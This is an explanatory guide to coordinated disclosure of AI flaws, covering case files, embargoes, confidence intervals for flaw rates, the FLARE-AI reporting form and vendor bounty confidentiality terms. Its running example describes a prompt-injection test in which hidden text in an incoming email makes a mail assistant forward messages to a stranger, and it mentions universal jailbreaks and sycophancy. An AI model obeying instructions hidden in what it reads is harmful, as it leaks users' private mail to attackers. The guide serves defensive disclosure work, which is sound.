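# Record-keeping and confidentiality in the coordinated disclosure of AI vulnerabilities

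## What coordinated disclosure is and why it needs records

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a fault privately, and telling the public only after the maker has had time to fix it. The practice, sometimes called responsible disclosure, comes from computer security, and researchers now use it for faults in AI systems too. Whoever sends in the finding is called the reporter, and the company or project responsible for the affected system is called the vendor. Sometimes a third party, called a coordinator, passes reports between them. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo.

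Most of this process happens in private, so the parties need records of it. If a vendor claims to have fixed a problem in a week and the reporter remembers three months of silence, outsiders can settle the dispute only from dated notes and letters. These records also tend to explain how to attack the system.

### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher is testing an AI assistant that reads and answers its user's email. She notices that the assistant sometimes follows instructions hidden in an incoming message and forwards private mail to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Understanding CVD*, a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, describes the stages that should come next. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it for ordinary software, but most of it also applies to AI systems.

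She writes up what she saw and sends it to the vendor. (CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a problem from its reporter, because one person may discover it and another send it in, but they are often the same person.) The vendor should first confirm that the report has arrived. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests doing this within two or three business days. The vendor's staff then try to reproduce the behaviour and decide how urgent it is compared with the rest of their queue.

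If the vendor does not answer, or if she suspects that other companies' assistants have the same weakness, she can bring in a coordinator. The coordinator also checks and ranks the report, and can manage a response involving several vendors.

The vendor then repairs the flaw. For the email assistant, the fix might be a filter that strips out hidden text, further training, or a rule that the assistant must ask its user before forwarding anything. CISA advises vendors to keep the reporter updated on their progress and to share the fix with her so that she can test it. The embargo holds throughout this period. Its length is negotiable, though many reporters set a deadline after which they will publish whether or not a fix exists. A longer embargo is not necessarily safer, because attackers may find the flaw on their own, as CISA points out, and every additional participant could leak it.

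At the end of the process, the vendor, the reporter and the coordinator can each publish an advisory. When CISA coordinates a case, it aims for all of them to disclose at the same time, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

CERT/CC's last stage is deployment, in which the organisations that run the product install the fix. A software vendor has a practical reason to publish, because customers who have not heard of a patch will not install it. This reason mostly does not apply to a hosted AI model, because the vendor changes the model on its own servers and most users get the fix without doing anything. The vendor still has this reason to inform companies that have built their own products on the model. CISA objects to silent fixes, where a vendor repairs a vulnerability and never mentions it, partly because it wants vendors to be accountable to customers. That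 reason also applies to hosted services, and CISA addresses its guidance to online service providers as well as software makers.

### Where the practice came from

The practice of keeping one record for insiders and another for everyone else is more than fifty years old. Jerome Saltzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun to collect every known way around the protections of Multics, an early operating system that many users shared. In *Repaired Security Bugs in Multics*, Saltzer (1973) wrote that the full list was available for individual study, but that distributing it widely before the repairs seemed unwise. He would publish each description once someone had fixed the problem.

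The unrepaired problems were listed separately in Saltzer's *List of Multics Security Holes* (1973), a memo dated two days later and addressed to twelve named people. A year later, recipients of Hunt's *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (1974) got personally labelled copies and were asked not to reproduce them. According to the covering note, this was because repairs could follow a schedule, with no need for a crash project, as long as the information stayed under control. Legitimate users were still to have access to the list, and the note includes an offer to prepare more labelled copies for them.

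In September 1999 MITRE, a US non-profit, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number so that databases, vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE and other authorised organisations assign the numbers, and can reserve one while an embargo is still running. The parties then use the number in their letters, while the public entry shows only that the number is reserved.

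The following year, a pseudonymous security consultant, rain forest puppy (2000), wrote in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* that vendors kept responding to published findings with complaints such as "we were never given a chance", or with appeals to an unwritten standard of advance notice. The consultant responded with a written policy that set a time limit. In the form that people usually cite, a vendor has five working days from the date of contact to reply, but need not fix anything in that time. An automatic email response does not count. If the vendor does not reply, the reporter should publish; if it does, the reporter may choose to wait longer. Rain forest puppy's *RFPolicy v2.0* (2000) describes the second version, which followed in October, as looser about timing and stricter about communication.

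Coordinated disclosure works only if someone records the date of contact. The complaint that prompted the policy was a dispute over who had told whom, and when.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is any behaviour or condition of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy. This wording is close to that of *FLARE-AI*, in which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed existing reporting systems and built a common one for AI. For example, a health chatbot has a flaw if it gives the right dose of a medicine when asked in English but twice the safe dose when asked in Portuguese, even though no attacker is involved.

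A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. The email assistant's flaw is a vulnerability because a stranger can exploit it by sending a message. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy breach has already happened. If someone sends the message and the assistant forwards a company's contracts, that is an incident, and the vulnerability may well remain after the company has dealt with the consequences.

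Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability more loosely, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers call this a hazard. I think the narrower sense is more useful for record-keeping because it helps people who must decide what to publish separate cases where details could help an attacker from cases where they mostly could not.

Definitions also differ on what a behaviour has to depart from to count as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This test is clear only where the vendor has written down what the model is for, so the paper also calls for vendors to publish fuller documentation of intent and scope. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of implicit policies, which covers more cases but leads to arguments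 about what the policy was.

The definition behind CVE is narrower than either. It requires a weakness that someone can exploit, with damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The email assistant plausibly qualifies because it leaks private mail, but the dosing error, regardless of how many people it hurts, probably doesn't.

### Flaws in AI systems and bugs that AI finds

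Flaws in AI systems are different from software bugs that AI tools have found, though people often confuse the two. When an AI tool discovers a memory error in a web browser, the flaw is in the browser, and its developers can reproduce the error, patch it and get a CVE number for it, as they would if a person had found it. However, AI tools increase the volume of reports. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that disclosure at AI scale was overwhelming software maintainers. Lessons from that work about dates, embargoes and publication can apply to flaws in AI systems, but those about reproducing and fixing the problem apply less well.

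Some vulnerabilities in AI systems are conventional bugs in the software around the model, and conventional records suit them. Cattell and colleagues, for example, list CVE entries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning libraries.

### Why AI flaws are harder to record

A model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next. The email assistant obeys the hidden instructions only sometimes, so a single transcript shows that this can happen, but not how often. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use, but a repeatable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how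 often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

The model may also change while people are still discussing the flaw. Vendors of hosted models often do not show users which version is running, and many retrain or adjust their systems continually. If the researcher repeats her test a month later and the flaw does not reappear, the reason may be a deliberate fix, a side effect of an unrelated update, or chance.

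Even a deliberate fix can be hard to describe. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually point to the correction, but the remedy for a model may be retraining, a change of architecture or a new statement of what the model is for. Cattell and colleagues add that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A filter might block the researcher's exact wording but let a paraphrase through. It is then more accurate to record a mitigation than a fix, along with any tests that support it. A mitigation makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without necessarily removing it.

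Reporters also have to decide whom to tell. Longpre and Appel note that flaws often transfer between similar AI systems, yet researchers may report a flaw to only one developer. According to Longpre and colleagues, recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the reporter has to notify everyone. Their FLARE-AI system lets a reporter send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. This reduces duplicated work, but it also brings more people into the embargo and involves several vendors, who may release their fixes on different days.

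Often no public identifier links the records of an AI vulnerability. In 2021 the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* still treated the assignment of CVE numbers to machine-learning flaws as a hypothetical. Three years later Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for flaws in machine-learning systems. They also described a way to bypass the security company Cylance's malware detector, for which CERT/CC published a note but which received no CVE number. Their count is now two years old, and CVE numbers for hosted services do exist, though Cattell and colleagues call them rare. Without a shared number, two vendors can work on the same flaw under different names, and a later reader may take it for two flaws.

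### The case file and the public record

A case file is the full private record of one finding. For the email assistant, it would hold the text of the hidden instructions, the transcripts, the settings the researcher used, her correspondence with the vendor and her test results for the fix. The public record is the part that anyone may read, typically an advisory and perhaps a CVE entry.

CISA's list of what a good advisory contains shows how an advisory differs from a case file. The list includes a description of the vulnerability, the affected products and versions, the root cause, information for judging the risk, any signs of exploitation, the available fixes and mitigations, the CVE number, and credit to the researcher if she agrees. A customer can act on this information, but the list does not include the date the vendor first heard of the problem or anything the vendor did between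 then and publication. Someone who wants to know whether the vendor was too slow needs material from the case file.

Publishing the whole file would answer the question but create new problems. The evidence for an AI flaw is often a piece of text, which an attacker can copy without understanding why it works. If another company's model shares the flaw, the text may still work there after the first company has fixed its own model. The transcripts may contain other people's private messages. The reporter may also not want her name made public. CISA asks vendors to consider accepting anonymous reports and acknowledges that researchers have faced threats over good-faith work.

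Leaving out the details, as in a notice that the vendor "resolved an issue affecting some messages", gives attackers very little to use but also leaves everyone else with nothing to check. An outsider can sometimes install an old version of ordinary software and repeat the test. The old version of a hosted model is usually unavailable once the vendor has changed it, so the case file may be the only remaining evidence of what the model did.

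## Describing the finding so that others can check it

A case file begins with a description of the finding. The researcher has to include enough detail for the vendor's engineers to reproduce the behaviour. Someone settling a dispute may also need the description two years later, when nobody can repeat the test, so it has to let that reader judge whether she ran the test properly.

"The assistant forwards private mail to strangers" is too little for others to check, even if it is true, because it omits which version of the assistant the reporter used, whether this happened once or every time, and whether the reporter had turned on an unusual setting.

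She can gather better evidence without risking anyone's mail. She opens two accounts of her own, fills the first with invented messages, and sends that account an email whose hidden text tells the assistant to forward a made-up lunch order to the second. If the lunch order arrives, the assistant has followed an instruction hidden in an incoming email. OpenAI, which pays for reports of this kind, requires any account that plays the victim to be a test account belonging to the researcher, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The assistant might treat a real contract more carefully than a lunch order, so she should note in her report that she invented the mail.

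### What to write down

The table shows how she might describe this test. The company and the dates are imaginary. Most of the fields match categories that Longpre and colleagues used to compare existing reporting forms in their FLARE-AI paper.

| Field | Entry for the email assistant | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 2026-014, the researcher's own number; no CVE number yet | Letters, transcripts and later tests all need to point to the same flaw. |
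| Vendor | Example Mail; another company supplies the model | The repair may fall to either company. |
| Product | Inbox assistant, summary feature | Another product built on the same model may have different instructions, filters and tools. |
| Model version | "Version 3" on the settings page; exact build unknown | If the flaw later disappears, a reader needs to know whether the model changed. |
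| Access route | Website; phone app and API (the connection for other programs) untested | A filter may protect one route and leave another open. |
| Settings | Defaults, memory off, a new conversation for each run | Memory, custom instructions or the degree of randomness can change the result. |
| Location | Netherlands | Versions and legal duties can differ from country to country. |
| Time of each test | 50 start times on 3 March 2026, in UTC | The vendor can look up each run in its logs and see which build was running. |
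| Expected behaviour | Summarises the email and forwards nothing | Without this, a reader may take the behaviour for a feature. |
| Observed behaviour | Forwarded the lunch order in 14 of 50 runs | Others can compare their own counts with hers. |
| Policy breached | Help page: the assistant forwards mail only at the user's request (copy from 3 March) | The vendor may rewrite the page later. |
| Severity, and who judged it | Researcher: high (4 March). Vendor: medium (11 March) | The two may disagree, and a lone "medium" would hide that. |
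| Other systems affected | None tested | A blank could mean that other systems are safe or that nobody looked. |
| Evidence | Full text of the email, all 50 transcripts, session identifiers, the second account's inbox | Others can recount the 14 for themselves. |
| Already public? | No; the researcher plans to publish after the embargo | If attackers can already read about the flaw, the vendor has less time. |

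The dates on which she wrote to the vendor and the vendor replied go in the event log.

The model version is often the hardest field to fill in. Research Information's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce* advises scientists who use hosted models to name the exact version and to quote prompts word for word, since authors routinely paraphrase them. The researcher can always quote the prompt, but the vendor may not show the version. In that case, she should write "unknown" and rely on the start times, which the vendor can match against its own records. This is better than guessing, because an engineer might spend a day testing the wrong build. Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option to their form for much the same reason, after reviewers pointed out that reporters who didn't know the answer would otherwise have to choose a wrong one.

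Developers also said that a model's name can refer to too many different systems. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, with an optional mode for extended thinking. People use it through Anthropic's website, through the API or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. To repair a flaw, the developer needs to know the model, the version, the access route and the location. Most of the forms in the comparison ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

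The cause of the flaw is deliberately left out of the table. Academics who reviewed the FLARE-AI form doubted that an outsider could know whether training data, user feedback or the vendor's hidden instructions had produced a behaviour, particularly in a closed system. A reporter's theory about the cause may still be useful, and she can include it if she labels it as a theory.

Severity is also a judgement, and it depends on scale. The same academics gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. It may do little damage in a single conversation, but across millions the damage could be severe. Longpre and colleagues therefore split severity into two ratings, one for the individual and one for society. The email assistant would score high on the individual rating, since one forwarded contract could ruin a deal.

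Their form labels the policy field "potential policy violations". An earlier draft had "policy violations", which some reviewers read as an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter, who had made the system misbehave.

The reporter may not know whether other systems have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking every other vendor, or the companies that build on their models, for it. A coordinator can do that later. If the reporter writes "none tested", the coordinator knows those checks still need to be done.

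Good evidence also helps a true report stand out from false ones. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple has capped the number of bug reports each researcher may submit because AI-written reports of invented vulnerabilities were clogging its review process. Bynario, an Italian start-up, then found a serious flaw in macOS but could not report it because Apple had blocked its further submissions. These were ordinary software bugs, which an engineer can often confirm by running a short program. With an AI flaw, one failed attempt to reproduce it proves little, so a vendor's staff have even more reason to want evidence they can check quickly. Session identifiers help because they let the vendor find the conversation in its own logs, which the reporter could not have faked.

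### Counting how often the flaw appears

The assistant forwarded the lunch order in 14 of 50 runs, or 28%. Another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different count, so the record should include a range as well. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a formula in 1927 that works well for small counts:

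(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, p is the share of runs in which the flaw appeared, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 50 and p = 0.28, the interval is centered at 0.296 and extends 0.121 in each direction, from about 17% to 42%.

The vendor then changes the assistant, and the researcher repeats the same 50 runs. This time the assistant forwards the order twice, or 4% of the time, and Wilson's formula gives a range of about 1% to 13%. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −1% to 9%, and a flaw cannot appear less than never.)

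She can write that the flaw became rarer, because the two ranges do not overlap, but not that the vendor eliminated it, because it still happened twice. Even no failures in 50 runs would not have shown that it was eliminated, because the range would still reach 7%. She would need about 380 runs without a failure to bring the upper end below 1%. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. "An 86% reduction" is correct arithmetic, but the drop of 24 percentage points has a range of roughly 10 to 38 points. She could instead write "reduced, from 14 in 50 to 2 in 50", which is accurate and gives the reader the counts.

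These rates are for one email, and an attacker can send several. If each email independently had a 28% chance of working, at least one of five would work 81% of the time. With a 4% chance per email, the figure is still 18%.

A vendor may also decline to review a report because the rate is too low. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, but only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The lunch-order flaw would not qualify, because even the top of its range is only 42%. The threshold presumably spares reviewers from chasing one-off outputs, but it also excludes a flaw that would work on most victims within five emails. If a vendor rejects a report for this reason, the file should include the rate and the threshold, so that a later reader can see that the vendor did not dispute the finding itself.

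These calculations depend on an honest count. The researcher should settle on 50 runs before she starts, since stopping early after several successes would inflate the rate. She should keep every transcript, including the 36 in which nothing happened and any that ended in an error. Each run needs a new conversation, because otherwise the assistant's response to one email may affect its response to the next. A few runs with the same email but no hidden text are also worthwhile, to show that the assistant does not forward lunch orders without it.

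The interval accounts for chance but not for a fix that blocks only her exact wording. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, addresses this problem in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). It tries to give developers representative, reproducible examples, but it may hold back some of its attack texts to check whether a fix works on examples the developer has not seen. The researcher could do the same by sending the vendor six wordings and keeping four for the retest. This gives the vendor less to work with, so she should note that she held some back. She should also count the results for those four separately.

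An unrelated update could also have lowered the rate, so the record needs to list the version, settings and start times separately for the second set of runs, along with the vendor's account of what it changed.

### What the existing forms ask for

A researcher reporting a finding usually has to use a form that someone else designed. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the coordinators CERT/CC and CISA, and several public databases of AI failures. They looked at general features, such as whether a reporter could stay anonymous (3 of the 12 allowed it), and then went through the forms field by field. The shortest form, which the bug bounty company Bugcrowd runs for OpenAI, had 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI systems, had 53.

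More fields did not always cover more kinds of information. OpenAI's 7 fields covered 11 of the kinds in the comparison, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields covered 9. A framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered 21 kinds with 29 fields, while MITRE covered 19 with 53. Surprisingly, only CERT/CC and Google used their forms to ask whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, although the people who receive reports said they urgently needed to know this.

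Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators, child-safety groups and universities. In some sessions, security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form, but recipients wanted a detailed one.

The resulting system, FLARE-AI, opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third is a safety check. The answers to the first two sort the report into one of four kinds (real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards), and the reporter then sees only the questions relevant to that kind. Our researcher would answer no to the first, since nobody has lost any mail, and yes to the second, since a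 stranger could exploit the flaw, so hers would be a vulnerability report. The health chatbot that doubles a dose in Portuguese is closer to a hazard if nobody has yet taken the medicine.

She could finish after six required fields or fill in as many as 30. (An appendix to the paper gives the required number as six to eight.) The required fields are the reporter's identifier, the system, the classification, a description, the type of impact and a timestamp. The steps to reproduce the flaw, the figures on how often it appears, the evidence files and the public status are all optional. This makes sense for a form that must not scare off ordinary users, but it means a report can meet the form's requirements without giving anyone the means to check it.

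An older template is stricter on this point. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard flaw report in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* in 2025. According to Longpre and Appel, each report requires the system, timestamps, a description, how to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. The software fills in some fields on submission, and others are optional. The template's designers, several of whom later built FLARE-AI, already knew that the relevant questions depend on whether harm has occurred and whether an attacker is involved, and the FLARE-AI form opens with questions about both.

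The 2025 proposal included a central Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and send them to everyone affected, whereas with FLARE-AI the reporter chooses the recipients from a list that the software suggests. For a case file, it is sensible to send the finding through the FLARE-AI form and treat the 2025 template's required fields and the counts as compulsory.

FLARE-AI produces its reports in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can find it. It also offers JSON-LD, which links those labels to shared vocabularies so that software at two organisations can identify references to the same model. Conversion tools can rearrange one report to suit CERT/CC, CISA or a public database. If the report names a particular model, its developer appears among the suggested recipients.

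Labeling a report's fields does not guarantee that their contents are correct. The paper's sample report concerns an attack that extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models. Its system field lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to its description, the extracted matrices came from two other models, ada and babbage. A program that searched the system field for either model would miss this report. Someone still has to check that the fields match the description before sending the report.

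FLARE-AI stores no reports by default. The reporter creates the file, downloads it and decides whether to send it to anyone. Longpre and colleagues wanted to leave that decision with her, and recognised that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. She must therefore look after the file herself, because FLARE-AI will have no copy if she loses it before sending it.

The system is also very new. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One of its connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases. CERT/CC staff can examine a report, look for the same flaw at other vendors and issue a CVE number if one is warranted.

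The designers have shown that experts helped to shape the form, but not yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they list both as questions for future research. Their comparison with other forms also deserves some caution. FLARE-AI covered the most kinds of information, 22, but its own designers chose the kinds. They also collected the other forms over several months from July 2025, so some may have changed since. No common standard yet sets out what a report must contain. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a bill in the US Congress that would have the standards agency NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and support common definitions and a national database.

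### What to keep out of the file

Some evidence should never enter a case file, however much it would help others to check the finding. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, whether real or made by a model. Possessing it may be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues treat it as a strict liability offence, which means that good intentions are no defence. A researcher who saves an image to prove that a model produced it may therefore be committing an offence. She also must not repeat the test to measure how often the model produces such material, because every successful run would create more of it.

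Only one of the 12 systems in the comparison, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on findings that involve child sexual abuse material. Google directs people to a separate page for reporting illegal content. Child-safety experts recommended splitting the report in two. The reporter would send the details only to an authorised body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follow that body's instructions. A second report, without the material, could tell others that the model carries the risk. Some experts wanted this second report to have no free-text box, since even a detailed description might amount to distributing illegal content. Zhu and colleagues explain that FLARE-AI does not accept the material and refers the reporter to the authorities. The reporter's own file can then hold the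 name of the model, the date, the body contacted and any reference number it gave.

Instructions for making weapons raise a similar problem. Transluce reserves the right not to disclose details that would help someone produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This rule covers disclosure, but it is also a good reason not to keep spare copies. The file could name the general topic and include a qualified reviewer's opinion on whether the model's answer was accurate. The vendor can use the session identifier to find the full text in its own logs, if it has not yet deleted them.

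Personal data is a more common risk. The two test accounts keep most of it out, but a researcher who first notices a flaw in her own inbox may already have transcripts full of other people's messages. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists safeguarding privacy among the good-faith rules that accompany the 2025 template. She can usually reproduce the flaw with invented emails and delete the original transcripts. If an original is the only evidence, she can black out the names and addresses and note what she removed and when, so that nobody later mistakes the gaps for tampering.

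FLARE-AI's software scans free-text fields for personal information, but she should also check less obvious places. A screenshot may show a colleague's name in a browser tab, and a settings file may contain a password or an access key. The country is normally enough for the location field.

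## Reading the confidentiality terms before sending a report

Once the file is ready, the researcher needs to check what she would agree to by sending it. Some vendors ask only for silence while they work on a fix. Others require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that can keep a finding secret indefinitely. The terms may determine whether she can keep her own evidence, say when she reported the flaw, warn other vendors or speak to a regulator.

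A reporter should save a dated copy of the terms in the case file, because vendors change them. Anthropic closed one of its reporting programmes on 7 May 2026 and sent new reporters to its public bug bounty, which pays for reports. Under the bounty's rules, a finding stays subject to the version of the terms in force when the reporter disclosed it, so she may need that version long after the website shows a newer one.

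### What the terms can require

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) impose the strictest terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, here about biological threats. Participants must sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even one Anthropic has already resolved, or any other information related to the programme.

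That last item appears to cover the date of a report and the date of Anthropic's reply. The ban would also stop a participant from warning another vendor whose model has the same weakness. The programme's published rules contain no exception for regulators and do not mention keeping a copy. The NDA itself may settle both points, and some countries protect certain disclosures to the authorities regardless of the contract. She should ask about both before signing and get the answer in writing.

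Even without an NDA, a vendor can forbid publication through its bounty rules. Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Its rules support the right to publish, but they bar reporters from revealing a vulnerability's details, or even its existence, to anyone else until Anthropic gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for that permission, so the embargo continues if Anthropic doesn't reply. Under rain forest puppy's policy, a vendor that didn't reply lost its embargo. Anthropic's ban also prevents reporters from publishing the dates and, on a plain reading, from telling regulators.

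OpenAI makes a narrower request in its CVE assignment policy. It asks reporters not to share or publicise the details while it works on a fix, and promises to keep the report within OpenAI and relevant partners. Dates alone would probably not count as details. In a July 2024 version of its Bugcrowd terms, OpenAI required secrecy until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

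Despite the ban, Anthropic's public rules let researchers report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for a separate report to each affected organisation. She could therefore test a second assistant and tell its vendor what she found there. Forwarding her first report would be riskier, because it would reveal the first vendor's flaw to a third party.

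The same rules forbid researchers to "retain any data that you collect". This is presumably meant to protect customers, but taken literally it would cover her transcripts and leave her without evidence. Her test accounts contain only invented mail, so Anthropic has little reason to object to her keeping the transcripts. She should ask at the address Anthropic provides for questions about the policy and put the answer in the case file.

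Vendors may also claim the right to reuse a report. Participants in the biology bounty let Anthropic use, store, share and publish everything they submit indefinitely, so Anthropic could publish a jailbreak that its finder is not allowed to publish. The public bounty allows reuse only to address vulnerabilities, though this includes sharing details with third parties. A reuse clause does not by itself stop the reporter from keeping a copy, publishing dates or contacting anyone. However, the vendor could train the model on the wordings she sent, which may affect her retest and is another reason to hold some wordings back.

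Conditions on payment mostly concern the quality of the report. Anthropic's public bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if Anthropic's staff can reproduce it. Under these conditions, she may still keep a copy, publish the dates or contact others, unless another clause forbids it. In the biology bounty, a participant signs the NDA before learning whether Anthropic will pay, which it decides at its sole discretion. The NDA's ban on disclosure covers any jailbreak, so the participant apparently must keep a finding secret even if it earns nothing.

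### Legal protection

Many vendors offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic's public bounty includes one, but Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise binds only Anthropic, so a prosecutor or another company could still take legal action.

Safe harbor does not itself restrict copies, dates or contact with others, but she has to follow the rest of the policy to keep it. If she publishes after months of silence, she may lose the protection just when she needs it. The policy also forbids threats to disclose irresponsibly. Stating a publication date should still be acceptable, because Anthropic's 2025 policy asks reporters to include any plans to publish. She should present the date as a plan and keep it separate from any discussion of money.

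People who test models have less certain protection than people who test websites. The 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of models, although Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies and that safe harbor may not clearly apply. Both are AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

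Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that ordinary terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and that broad readings of these terms can deter researchers. A script that runs the lunch-order test 50 times might count as automatic data collection. Cohen and Sherrets want the law to protect good-faith AI research explicitly. They work for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for vendors.

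### How the programmes compare

OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July, doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and kept the NDA. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what the NDA covers. In April, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) listed all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications as covered by the NDA. If the current NDA has the same scope, a participant probably could not publish the dates of her correspondence.

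Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking, seems much more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report a jailbreak of the Claude Fable 5 model without signing an NDA, though Anthropic pays nothing. Reporters may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may send the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic confirms in a post about jailbreak severity that the programme exists on HackerOne, but does not give its terms there. The terms described here come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so a reporter should check them against the programme's rules on the day she submits.

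| Programme | Keep a copy? | Publish the dates? | Warn other vendors? | Speak to a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public security bounty | Ask; the rule on retaining data is unclear | After written confirmation | Yes, about flaws in their own services | After written confirmation; no exception stated |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Depends on the NDA | Only with consent | Only with consent | Depends on the NDA and local law |
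| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it | Ask | After coordinating the timing | Yes | Ask |
| OpenAI, security reports | Ask; the 2024 terms required deleting other people's data | Probably | Not the details, during a fix | Ask |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Depends on the NDA | Probably not | Probably only with consent | Depends on the NDA and local law |

A researcher can also report a biology jailbreak to Anthropic without joining the bounty. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone may use to report universal jailbreaks, and mentions no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far in writing that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send such a finding. But Anthropic does not promise on that page to acknowledge reports.

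According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less. All three exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes, so the first thing to check is whether the finding is in scope.

### When a finding is out of scope

Many AI companies have no disclosure programme with terms to compare. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, taken from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts. They found no disclosure channel at 96 companies (36%), although two of those may have shut down. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies.

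The policies that mention AI cover some flaws far more often than others. Flaws defined by a conventional security goal, such as keeping data private, were in scope 91% of the time. The figure was 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it), 80% for adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and 71% for prompt injection. It fell to 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaking and 17% for hallucination.

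The email assistant's flaw therefore has a good chance of being in scope, particularly if the researcher describes it as a leak of private mail. The health chatbot's dosing error would probably be out of scope, although it could hurt more people. Piao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in public records of AI failures. Most incidents concerned content safety, while vendors' policies focused on technical vulnerabilities.

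Another 44% of the companies had a reporting channel but did not mention AI reports, so a reporter has to guess whether the company wants them. The study gives small start-ups the same weight as large developers, and it covers what companies promise in their policies, which may differ from how their staff treat a report.

An out-of-scope report can easily get lost. Suppose someone reports the chatbot's dosing error to a bounty program that excludes harmful output. A reviewer closes the report and suggests the feedback button or a general safety address. The button gives no receipt, and the address sends an automatic reply. Nobody has judged the severity, opened a case or told the engineers, so the vendor may later say truthfully that it has no record of the error.

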